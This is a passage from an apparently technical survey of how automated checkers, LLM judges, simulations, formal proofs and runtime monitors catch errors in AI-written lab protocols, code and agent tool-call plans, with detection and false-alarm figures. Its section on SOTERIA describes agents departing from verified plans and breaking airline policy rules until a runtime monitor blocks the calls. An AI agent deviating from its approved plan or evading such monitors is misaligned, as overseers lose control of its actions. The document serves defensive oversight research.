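Both counts compare a plan with one reference, so a different but workable plan scores badly. The order count is especially strict. If a plan is correct except for a missing first action, every later action is one place too early and counts as an error.

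Grigorev and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.65 for detection, but don't give the recall and precision that F1 combines. That score could come from a checker with 65% for both, or from one with 90% recall and 51% precision. An overseer would find these very different to work with, since about half of the second checker's flags would be wrong.

### Models judging formal plans and their own work

Formal plans are useful for testing judges because a validator can supply the right answer. In the best-known early test, by Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 approved most of the block-stacking plans that remained invalid. Rahmani and colleagues summarise that study and a later one by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) as showing that self-critique made plans in closed domains worse. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

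Newer benchmarks break the skill into smaller questions. ACPBench (Kokel et al., 2025) covers 13 formal domains, with questions such as whether an action is possible in a given state and whether a plan is valid. A program works out the correct answers from PDDL, so the test needs no human judgments. Its successor, ACPBench Hard, requires models to write out their answers. These tests measure whether a model can apply preconditions correctly once it has them, not whether it knows, for example, that a flat sale needs a 30-day wait.

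Models that write better plans are not always better at finding errors in plans. In StepBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most valid plans but found fewer wrong steps than Gemini 3 Flash. Using a separate critic does not always help either, as the October 2026 experiment with older models showed.

Chang and colleagues tested for favouritism by having GPT, Gemini and Claude models score procedures from all three families. The ranking was the same whichever model judged, which rules out a bias large enough to change the order. A judge could still overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself, as happened with the medical images.

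Unlike VAL, recent judges can also give different verdicts when they score the same plan again. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same GPT-5.4 plans three times against reference answers. Across seven sets of problems, the gap between the highest and lowest success rate averaged 6.8 percentage points and reached 12 for planning meetings.

One inexpensive precaution is to have the judge model assess each procedure twice. To collect training data for How2Judge, Chang and colleagues ran GPT-5 twice on each procedure and kept only the cases where its verdicts matched. An overseer could instead send the cases with conflicting verdicts to a person. A second run would not expose an error that the judge misses every time.

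## What do the checks catch in laboratory protocols?

Few people can judge a laboratory protocol by reading it, so Chang and colleagues left specialist procedures out of their human test. But robots now carry out some protocols, and a program can check the parts that depend on the robot.

Checking before the run is especially useful because a flawed protocol may finish without an error message and produce wrong measurements. In a self-driving laboratory, a program uses each set of results to choose the next experiment, so wrong measurements also affect that choice.

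### Four layers of checking

| Layer | Question | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Does the file use machines, commands and settings that exist? | A command for a machine the laboratory doesn't own |
| Robot executability | Can the machines physically make these moves? | An arm pushes a plate into a closed device |
| Step dependencies | Does each step have what it needs when it begins? | Someone weighs a sample on scales that are switched off |
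| Rules for the type of experiment | Will the measurements mean what the scientist thinks they mean? | One pipette tip touches a DNA sample and then the control that should contain no DNA |

A protocol with the pipette error can pass the first two layers, because the file is in the right format and the robot can make every move. But the tip may carry DNA into the control, which should show what the test reports when no DNA is present. The scientist then can't rely on the comparison with the control.

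A plan validator could catch all four errors if its domain model included the right facts, such as "the tip is clean". The layers differ mainly in who knows the rules. A robot's manufacturer can supply the list of commands, but the rule about tips has to come from someone who understands the experiment.

### Can the robot run it?

CLAIRify (2023) was an early system that paired a language model with a checking program. The model translates written instructions into a language for laboratory robots. The program checks the translation's syntax and whether it follows some handwritten rules, including limits set by the laboratory's equipment, then returns any errors to the model for another attempt. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM* that these checks do not fully test whether the robots can physically carry out the translated instructions.

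PRISM adds a simulated laboratory. Once a model has written the robot commands, the laboratory's control software checks that the file is complete and that each machine accepts its commands. Digital copies of the machines then carry out the protocol. The simulation stops if objects collide, a plate is missing or an arm can't reach its target. The model receives an English description of the problem and revises the file. A researcher reads the version that passes.

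Hsu and colleagues gave six models the same plan for copying and measuring DNA. Only GPT-5's commands ran in the simulation on the first attempt. The other five models all failed to open devices before loading plates. With feedback, each produced commands that ran by the second or third attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed every instance of the mistake after one error message, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the instance in the message and needed another round.

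The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, eventually passed every simulated check with a protocol that would have given wrong readings. It had left out the command to peel the seal off the plate before measurement, and a researcher had to point this out. The omission left an ordinary precondition unmet, but the simulation had no rule that a plate must be unsealed before the reader measures it. The simulation also doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology.

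The researchers then tested whether a model could find physical errors without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the same plate reader. When the model reviewed its commands, it found the conflict and moved one plate, then found that this plate was now in the way and moved it again. It finally declared the protocol ready, although the arm would still have hit closed devices and some plates faced the wrong way.

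This was one model on one protocol, so it doesn't give an error rate. A plan validator could catch the closed devices without a physics simulation, using the precondition "the device is open". The direction of the plates is harder to reduce to a short rule, because it depends on the layout of the laboratory.

#### Do the commands match the text?

Commands that a robot can run may still differ from what the scientist wrote. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven language models convert 30 written protocols into structured steps. A program with fixed rules then expanded the steps into commands. A single washing step could become 34 commands, so comparing them with the original protocol by hand would be tedious.

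Another language model compared the commands with the original text, looking for missing steps, wrong quantities and steps in the wrong order. If it found an error, the translator tried again, for up to three attempts in total. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, two of the weaker translators improved from about 40% accuracy to between 70% and 80%. Using GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the checker barely improved any translator's accuracy.

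GPT-5 was the most accurate of the seven translators, at 99.8%, so a model that does a task well may still be little help in checking it. Choi and colleagues say GPT-5 and Llama passed output too readily, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both also rejected many of the weaker models' translations three times in a row. Their feedback may also have been less useful.

### Does each step have what it needs?

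One way to check dependencies is to write them as rules. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (Karpodinis and Kalles, 2026) describes a prototype that gets these rules from a language model. The model generates many situations, such as someone zeroing a set of scales while the power is on or off, and labels each as plausible or not. If the power is on in nearly all the plausible cases, a program makes "power on" a precondition for zeroing the scales.

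This resembles the way SAGE learned rules from a robot's logs, except that here a language model invents the logs. The method needs no broken equipment, but it can't supply a precondition that the model hasn't learned.

*BioPRM* (October 2026) takes the other approach and trains a checker that uses no explicit rules. Its test set has 2,649 biological protocols of up to seven steps, with 11,701 steps in total. About half of the protocols contain an error. Language models made the errors by altering existing protocols, and each wrong step has one of four labels:

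- **Action:** the operation doesn't suit the experiment.
- **Object:** the material is wrong for the operation.
- **Parameter:** an amount, time or other setting is wrong.
- **State:** something the step needs isn't ready or is no longer available.

State errors are the unmet preconditions that a plan validator looks for.

BioPRM is based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers had already adapted to write protocols. It reads the scientist's question and the full protocol, then gives each step an error score. The score depends on the text up to that step and on a numerical representation of the whole protocol, so later steps can affect it. Separate outputs score the whole protocol and predict the type of each error.

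BioPRM first learns from labelled protocols, and then also from pairs that differ in a single entry, where it must give the altered step the higher error score. The researchers used a separate set of protocols to choose how high a score must be to raise a flag.

On the test set, BioPRM flagged 70.27% of the wrong steps and 1.61% of the sound ones. At the level of whole protocols, it flagged 1,038 of the 1,304 faulty ones (79.60%) and 126 of the 1,345 sound ones (9.37%).

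BioPRM did worst on state errors, flagging and correctly labelling only 49.04% of them. It may have flagged more, because this figure counts a flag with the wrong label as a miss. Its F1 score was 60 out of 100 for state errors and 85 for wrong actions.

One likely reason is that it saw few examples. State errors made up 9% of the wrong steps in training and 2% of the matched pairs. They may also be harder to detect, since a wrong action can look odd by itself, while a state error may be apparent only to a reader who tracks earlier steps.

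#### Comparison with general models

The researchers also asked general language models to judge the same protocols.

| Checker | Step coverage | Step false alarms | Protocol coverage | Protocol false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.5% | 18.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% |
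| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 42.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 38.7% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 11.8% |

Qwen and BioPRM had nearly the same false-alarm rate for whole protocols, but BioPRM caught 80% of the faulty ones and Qwen caught 51%. Claude's detection rate came within about four percentage points of BioPRM's, but it flagged half of the sound protocols, so an overseer using it would have to investigate many protocols that have no faults.

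The comparison favours BioPRM in some ways. The researchers could adjust its threshold for raising a flag, but each general model gave only a yes-or-no verdict. The general models also had to answer with a single digit and no explanation, and they didn't include the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

High coverage doesn't make a checker useful if it also flags most sound protocols. One checker, which was trained on medical reasoning and which the researchers adapted to this test, caught 99.9% of the faulty protocols but also flagged 99.8% of the sound ones, so its flags barely helped tell them apart. If errors were rarer in ordinary use than in this test, a larger share of even a good checker's flags would be false alarms.

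#### Why artificial errors may flatter a trained checker

The same process produced the errors in BioPRM's training and test sets. Unlike the general models, the checker was trained on errors of this kind, so it may have learned to recognise alterations made by a language model, which could be easier than recognising mistakes in biology.

One published example comes from a protocol for analysing DNA sequences on a computer. The original step compares a set of sequence readings with a draft assembly, but the altered step compares the draft assembly with itself. A checker could flag the repeated phrase without knowing anything about DNA. A scientist's mistake, such as copying a plausible setting from a similar experiment, might leave no such clue.

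The researchers kept protocols that answered the same question in the same part of the data, but they did not check whether different parts contained text from the same source document. They also did not check for overlap with the protocols used to train Llama to write them. Some of the test material may therefore have appeared in training.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Two people with biological expertise reviewed each protocol the team collected itself, but nobody did this for the protocols from SciRecipe, an existing dataset. Some of the altered steps in those protocols may be harmless, and a checker that correctly passed them would be marked wrong.

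### What about mistakes that people really made?

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens a written protocol before turning it into robot commands. A language model looks for a defect and proposes a small repair, and the system checks that the repair fixes the problem without changing the rest of the protocol. This can take up to 12 rounds. If the text doesn't contain enough information to settle a question, LabCompiler is supposed to leave it for a person. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the system on artificial and naturally occurring errors.

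The artificial test has 2,000 altered protocols. The other test has 259 protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, with mistakes that experts found and corrected. For each protocol, a system had to identify which of four types of error it contained and then repair it.

| System | Right type, artificial errors | Right type, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 43.6% |
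| LabCompiler, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.9% | 54.4% |
| LabCompiler with troubleshooting notes | 77.6% | 76.8% |

LabCompiler wrote the troubleshooting notes after comparing its repairs of 400 other artificial errors with the correct versions. The notes added 11 points on artificial errors and 22 on natural ones, so practice on artificial errors can help with real mistakes.

This is somewhat reassuring about BioPRM, but the two systems learn differently. LabCompiler's notes are general written advice, while BioPRM's training changes the model itself and could pick up subtler quirks of the artificial errors. The experts also kept only natural cases with a clear main defect and a reliable correction, so protocols with several interrelated problems would probably be harder.

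#### Finding an error and repairing it

Li and colleagues also scored the repairs. A full repair earns 100 points, a partial one 50 and a failed one none. Two language models did the scoring, and their averages stayed within two points of those from biologists who scored a sample. These are LabCompiler's results on the artificial errors, with its notes:

| Error | Right type | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
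| Missing step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Wrong setting or material | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Two steps that disagree | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 64.2% | 35.3 |

LabCompiler was good at detecting missing steps but much worse at replacing them. Its repair score was highest for conflicts between steps, probably because one of the two steps usually contains the right value. The model has to supply a missing step from its own knowledge.

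Compared with a single attempt at diagnosis and repair, repeated checking also raised the repair score more for inconsistent steps (10.4 points) than for missing steps (1.7 points).

A low repair score on vague instructions may not be a bad sign. If the instruction is to add "an appropriate amount", the original number may be impossible to recover, and asking the scientist would be better than guessing.

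Every protocol in both tests contains an error, so the results include no false-alarm rate. They also don't show how often LabCompiler would detect an error in a mixed set of protocols. A system that tended to report missing steps would do well on the first row of the table even if it often did so for sound protocols. False alarms could do more harm here than in a system that only raises flags, because LabCompiler might change something that was right while trying to repair it.

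After the screening, LabCompiler assigns parts of the protocol to people and parts to machines. In a separate test of 100 protocols, it produced commands that passed the machines' own checks for 63.3% of the parts meant for automation, compared with 50.4% for the best general model. Nobody ran these experiments, so the figures measure only whether the machines could accept the commands.

#### Other tests of protocol errors

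The best-known earlier test is the protocol section of LAB-Bench (2024), which asks multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting. On its 108 public questions, GPT-4o scored 53%, people 79%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83% and LabCompiler 86%. Models can now score higher than people on this test, but choosing from a list of possible corrections is easier than judging whether a protocol contains an error.

BioLP-bench and BioProBench test whether models can identify errors in protocols. BenchBench-Protocol (2026) uses changes that scientists made when they adapted protocols for their own work. These changes are closer to what an overseer would encounter than changes made by a language model.

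### Does a list of rules help?

In *AEGIS* (July 2026), Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues wrote and tested 22 rules for particular types of experiment, covering five families of laboratory work. One requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and a control with no DNA. Others cover the order of samples, missing mixing steps and liquids from the wrong container.

AEGIS gives a language model these rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the protocol's Python code. In a single response, the model identifies the type of experiment, goes through the rules and decides whether the protocol passes. Covering another type of experiment requires adding rules to the list but not changing the program.

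The test used 24 protocols. The researchers inserted one error into each of 13 and took the other 11, which they expected to be sound, from the robot manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library. But two of the tutorials reused a pipette tip when they shouldn't have, and the models flagged them.

Setty and colleagues therefore scored the results two ways. Strict scoring keeps the original labels, so flags on the two tutorials count as false alarms. Adjusted scoring counts those tutorials as faulty, which gives 15 faulty protocols and nine sound ones. Adjusted scoring seems fairer because the errors are real. However, if the models' flags led the researchers to those errors, there may be others that every model missed.

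Under adjusted scoring, the false alarms were:

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The rules reduced false alarms for all five models. Under strict scoring, the best three would have had three false alarms in 11 protocols (27%) instead of one in nine (11%).

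Every model caught all 13 inserted errors, with or without the rules. The result without the rules is less impressive, because GPT-4o flagged 23 of the 24 protocols and could hardly have missed an error. The rules seem to help by specifying which problems matter.

The researchers also tried the rules without a language model, using a program that searched the code for suspicious patterns. It missed five of the 15 faulty protocols: four with inserted errors and one of the tutorials. In some cases, the code reused a tip because a setting inside a loop kept its default value. A pattern search may miss this kind of error, but a language model can work out what the loop does.

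In a further test, Claude Opus 4 checked three protocols with two or three errors each and found all eight. This is an advantage over a plan validator that stops at the first failure, though three protocols is a very small sample.

#### How far to trust the result

The main test is also small. It has nine sound protocols, so each false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points. A checker that misses one error in ten would still catch all 13 about a quarter of the time.

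Every inserted error broke one of the 22 rules. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a test of rule coverage. A real protocol can also contain errors that none of the rules cover.

Setty and colleagues expect an incomplete list to make the checker too cautious, since the models flagged more protocols when they had no rules at all. But a model with a partial list might instead treat it as complete and ignore everything else. A simple test would be to remove one rule and see whether the model still catches the error that breaks it.

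### Failures that no reading of the text can reveal

A robot can carry out a sound protocol badly. It may fail to pick up a tip, draw in an air bubble or leave some of the liquid behind. These errors don't change the text or the code, so someone or something has to watch the robot to catch them.

Some expensive liquid-handling robots monitor the pressure in each pipette. The cheaper robot used with AEGIS has no such sensors, so Setty and colleagues pointed a webcam at it. A program compares four pictures of each transfer with pictures of normal transfers. When tested on recordings, the program caught 23 of 36 staged failures but also flagged six of ten normal transfers.

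For live use, the researchers added a model that can interpret images. The robot pauses only if this model confirms the problem. They staged each failure five times:

| Failure | Caught when the model saw only suspicious transfers | Caught when the model saw every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | not tested separately |
| Some red dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some yellow dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
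| Some water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Showing the model every transfer would cost about $10 for a plate of 96 samples, compared with $1.63 for only the suspicious ones. Showing transfers to the model helped with leftover dye but not with water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip.

The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failure. If a protocol uses the same tip for several samples, the robot may have contaminated the next sample by then.

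## What do the checks catch in code and in plans made of tool calls?

A laboratory robot's protocol ends up as code, and programmers were checking code for unmet preconditions long before language models wrote any. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published it in 1969. A *Hoare triple* has the form

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

The triple means that if the precondition *P* holds before the code *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. For example, if *x* is 3 and the code adds 1 to *x*, then *x* is 4 afterwards. A program that runs forever satisfies every triple, because *Q* only has to hold if *C* finishes.

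A contract gives a piece of code its own *P* and *Q*. When one call follows another, the facts known after the first must imply the precondition of the second. Here is a small example, adapted from Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, in which a program should read files only from a user's documents folder:

```
name = ask_user()
path = join("/home/user/documents/", name)
text = read(path)
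```

| Call | Precondition | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_user` | none | the name is a non-empty piece of text |
| `join` | the folder and the name are both non-empty | the path is the folder followed by the name |
| `read` | the path leads to somewhere inside the documents folder | the text is the file's contents |

The first call guarantees what the second needs, but the second doesn't guarantee what the third needs. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so if the user types `../private.txt`, the path leads to `/home/user/private.txt`, outside the documents folder. The program would work in almost any ordinary trial, since few people type two dots. Rejecting names that contain them would supply the missing guarantee.

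A plan validator simulates one plan from one known starting state. This program must be safe for every name someone might type, and longer programs also branch and loop, so a checker must reason about many states at once. Programmers therefore start with checks that take less work.

| Check, from cheapest to strongest | What it could find in a program like this |
|---|---|
| Parsing | A missing bracket |
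| Type checking | A number where `join` needs text |
| Static analysis | A user's text reaching `read` with no test in between |
| Contracts tested as the program runs | A path outside the folder, when somebody enters one |
| Proof | Whether any name at all could lead outside the folder |

### Parsing and type checking

A parser checks whether code follows the grammar of its language, and even weak models usually write code that does. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote 1,260 programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. Of these, 926 were wrong and 42 had syntax errors, so parsing would have caught only 4.5% of the wrong programs.

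Type checking goes further by checking that each function receives the right type of value, such as a number or a piece of text. These types are simple preconditions on the function's inputs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the errors that stopped model-written TypeScript from compiling were type errors and the other 6% were syntax errors.

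They used this to steer models while they wrote. A language model produces code one token at a time, and their method checks each token before adding it:

1. The model proposes a token.
2. A program tests whether some continuation could turn the code so far into a complete program with no type errors.
3. If so, the token stays. Otherwise the program rules it out, and the model proposes another.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker would need the finished program. The paper's checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model add it but not close the bracket directly after `num`.

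The method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, but the number of programs that behaved correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. Many programs must have had errors unrelated to types, or have remained wrong even with correct types. Some programs still failed to compile because the method steered the model away from its first choice, and the model then added one pointless operation after another until it reached its length limit.

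Type checkers also raise some false alarms. One program in the study built up a list from an empty one, which works when the code runs. TypeScript rejected the program because it inferred a type for the empty list that allows no elements. Mündler and colleagues note that this quirk also confuses expert programmers.

All of these models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and today's best models probably make far fewer type errors in popular languages. That would make a clean compile even weaker evidence that a program is correct.

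### Following the values without running the code

A static analyser reads a program without running it and works out what could happen at each line. In the file example, it could follow the user's text from `ask_user` to `read` and flag the lack of a test. No analyser can answer such questions correctly for every program, so its designers have to accept some missed errors, some false alarms or both.

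Language models can also do this job. In an update on Glasswing, its bug-finding project, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software that it rated serious. Outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Such a low share of false flags helps whoever has to read them, but the figures give neither coverage nor a false-alarm rate. The code also came from established projects, and new code written by a language model may have different faults.

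#### HoarePrompt

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *HoarePrompt*, had models carry out Hoare's kind of reasoning in plain English. The system works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and describes the permitted inputs, such as "xs is a list of integers".
2. It goes through the program and describes what must be true after each part. After a line that stops the program if the list is empty, the description becomes "xs is a list of integers, and xs is not empty".
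3. For a loop, it describes the state after each of the first three passes, then uses these descriptions to work out the state when the loop ends.
4. The system adds the descriptions to the program as comments, and the model judges whether the program does what the task asked.

One test program updated its best result so far only once, after the loop, instead of on every pass, because one line was wrongly indented. Qwen2.5-72B detected the bug in 35% of attempts without the comments and 85% with them.

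The main test used 645 solutions to programming-contest problems, about half of them wrong. People wrote all of them, so the results may not carry over to model-written code. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B. (Bouras and colleagues count a verdict of "correct" as positive, so these figures are converted from theirs.)

| Method | Coverage | False-alarm rate | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
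| Ask the model directly | 77.4% | 61.8% | 2.6 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | 47.3% | 28.6% | 3.2 |
| HoarePrompt, summarising each loop at once | 61.3% | 38.2% | 23.1 |
| HoarePrompt | 59.1% | 33.3% | 196.0 |
| Run tests that the model wrote | 99.3% | 94.8% | 5.6 |

Compared with step-by-step reasoning, HoarePrompt caught 12 percentage points more of the wrong programs and wrongly flagged 5 points more of the correct ones, while using 61 times as many tokens. The version that summarises each loop in one step gave much of the benefit with about an eighth of HoarePrompt's tokens. With either version, an overseer would miss about four in ten wrong programs and have to investigate at least a third of the correct ones. Qwen2.5 is an old model, and a stronger one might track the state well enough without the comments.

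### Comparing code with a formal request

HoarePrompt uses a language model to reach the final verdict, while Astrogator, which Councilman and colleagues built for Ansible, uses a program. Someone first writes the request in a restricted language that reads like English, such as "install numpy". A handmade knowledge base supplies details, including the package's name on each operating system. Astrogator then works out which changes the request calls for and which changes the code would make, and passes the code if it would make all the requested changes.

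The researchers wrote formal requests for 21 tasks and used Astrogator to check the 1,260 programs. They determined which programs were correct by testing them on virtual machines, or by inspecting them manually where the tests couldn't run.

| Astrogator's verdict | Wrong programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 856 | 57 |
| Passed | 70 | 277 |
| Total | 926 | 334 |

Coverage was 92.4% and the false-alarm rate was 17.1%. A pass raised the chance that a program was correct from 27% to 80%.

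Even without Astrogator, a trial run on a spare machine would have exposed about 65% of the wrong programs, because they crashed or never finished. Another 283 had no such obvious fault. Astrogator missed 70 wrong programs in total, so it caught at least 75% of these 283, even if all its misses were among them.

The misses were concentrated in a few tasks. In one, the program had to copy a file from one place to another on a remote computer. Instead, 49 programs copied it from the controlling computer, and Astrogator passed them because the result would be right if both computers had the same file. Astrogator listed this assumption in its output, but the researchers counted a pass regardless of the assumptions. A user who read the list could have rejected all 49. Leaving out this task raises coverage to 97.6%.

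Astrogator missed some other errors because it allowed changes that nobody requested. One task was to restart a computer if needed, and Astrogator passed programs that restarted it every time.

False alarms were also concentrated, with 22 of the 57 coming from one task, setting a system variable to "C". The knowledge base had only the line `LC_ALL=C`, so Astrogator rejected programs that wrote `LC_ALL="C"`, which works just as well. This is the same kind of mistake as requiring a tea bag in the cup before pouring the water. Until someone corrects the rule, a batch of flags on the same task may all have one cause.

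### Who writes the specification?

A specification states what code must do or must never do. Councilman and colleagues wrote their specifications by hand, in a language they designed so that a user could read a request and confirm it. They suggest that a language model could write the first draft, but they didn't test this.

Kamran and colleagues have the user pick a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains two dots". The property becomes a precondition on every function that accesses files. The model must write its code in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier proves that each precondition holds. A user or team can choose the property once and reuse it for later programs.

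In their one case study, GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt, which cost 11 cents. It did so by giving its own function a precondition that ruled out dangerous names, so the caller must still make sure that the name is safe. The researchers also had to check that GPT-4's preconditions didn't contradict each other, because a function with contradictory preconditions could never be called and would pass the verifier without doing anything.

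A model can also infer what the code should do. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads a software package, infers general properties that should hold, and tries many inputs to find one that violates them. It found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, but people validated the findings extensively before reporting them.

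This validation matters because a model can get the expected answer wrong. In the HoarePrompt experiment, the tests that Qwen2.5-72B wrote rejected 95% of the correct programs, which Bouras and colleagues attribute to wrong expected outputs. Such tests can help a person decide where to look, but an overseer couldn't use them to reject code automatically. A newer model would write better tests, but they might still contain the same errors as the code.

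### What changes when proofs become cheap

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic's report also describes a project in which Claude worked with the verification company Theorem and proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some libraries needed repairs before the proofs could succeed.

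Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. People could not review that much text, but they don't have to, because a proof checker does it. Kleppmann (2025) made this argument in *Prediction* before the project appeared. He thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it.

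For that to work, somebody must decide what "correct" means. The library project avoided most of this work by using tests that already existed. Each library came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs cover every permitted input, rather than only the inputs tried. Not crashing is a sensible requirement for almost any library, so nobody had to describe what each one was for.

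The resulting guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out its limits:

- It covers 239 test entry points, about two per library. Code that these tests don't reach has no guarantee.
- It applies to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- It assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If a real computer behaves differently, the proof may not apply.
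- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's own built-in tests, but not wrong answers.

For example, an image library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy the property. The project is therefore a poor example of replacing code review altogether. Reviewers no longer have the laborious job of looking for memory errors in the proved code, but they still need to read the property and consider what it leaves out.

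### Plans made of tool calls

An agent books flights or edits files by calling tools, so its plan is a kind of program. Two systems from 2026 check these plans before the agent acts. SPIN checks only the plan's structure, while SOTERIA uses Dafny to prove that the plan follows written rules.

| | SPIN | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | A plan format and a list of known agents | Contracts for the tools and formal versions of the policies |
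| What the check can detect | Mismatched lists, wrong numbering, unknown agents, references to later steps | Unmet preconditions, dead ends, broken policies |
| What it can't detect | Whether a step makes sense | Violations of rules that nobody wrote down |

#### SPIN

Ozaki and Patel (2026) tested *SPIN* on industrial maintenance, where a model divides a request among several specialised agents. A plan consists of four lists: the tasks, the agents, the earlier steps each task depends on, and the expected outputs. SPIN checks that the lists have the same length, the numbering has no gaps, every dependency points to an earlier step, and every agent exists. If a check fails, the model gets the errors and tries again.

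SPIN checks the dependencies that the model declared, but it can't detect one that the model left out. Suppose step 1 forecasts when a pump will fail and step 2 fetches the sensor readings needed for the forecast. If step 1 doesn't list the readings as a dependency, the plan still passes.

Ozaki and Patel tested 141 plans from each of five models and compared how many passed with and without the validator's help. With its help, Llama 4 Maverick's pass rate rose from 69.5% to 100%. A GPT-OSS model's rose only from 2.1% to 17%, and two other models showed no improvement.

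The GPT-OSS result also shows that a structural flag reveals little about a plan's content. The check rejected 98% of this model's original plans, though a person might have been able to follow many of them. Ozaki and Patel didn't measure how many rejected plans were otherwise sound. The flags are still useful for software that can't read a badly formatted plan.

SPIN as a whole raised the share of tasks accomplished from 63.8% to 70.6% and cut tool calls from 11.8 to 6.8 per run. These changes are not all due to the validator, because SPIN also stops early when a language model judges that the steps so far are enough to answer the request. The number of tokens sent to models rose by about 5%, while the average run became 55 seconds shorter.

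#### SOTERIA

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of rule. A tool contract covers a single call, for example by requiring a payment to be for a positive amount. A policy covers several calls, such as "before cancelling a reservation, check that the passenger hasn't flown any of it".

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the airline allows this within 24 hours of booking. A model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is 24 hours or less or refuses if it is more. Every call has suitable inputs, but the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

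SOTERIA turns the plan into statements for Dafny to prove. Let Σ stand for everything known at some point in the plan, including the guaranteed results of earlier calls, and let *g* be the condition for taking a particular branch. A call to tool *a*, with precondition *P*ₐ, passes if

Σ and *g* together imply *P*ₐ

Dafny also checks that the plan can't reach a point where no branch applies. To check the policies, SOTERIA adds an imaginary log that records each call's position, inputs and result. The cancellation policy requires every "cancel" entry to come after a "check flown" entry for the same reservation, with a result showing that the passenger hasn't flown. The plan above has no such entry, so Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tool. This plan has branches, unlike the plans that VAL checks, and the proof covers all of them.

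If a plan fails, the model gets the error and can try up to eight more times. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans eventually passed when the model could use ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. Without them, 38 of 60 passed.

#### A verified plan can still go wrong

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time and counted how often the agents broke a rule on 50 airline tasks.

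| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without any checks | 13 | 27 |
| With proof | 10 | 24 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| With a monitor as well | 0 | 0 |

Proving properties of the plan barely helped by itself, because the agent could still depart from the plan. The improvement came mainly from the monitor, which checks each call against the rules just before it runs and blocks any call that would break one. The agent can then consult the plan to see what to do instead.

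A language model was a much weaker guard. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the airline tasks and a second call to the same model judged each action, 82% of tasks had no violation, the same as with no guard.

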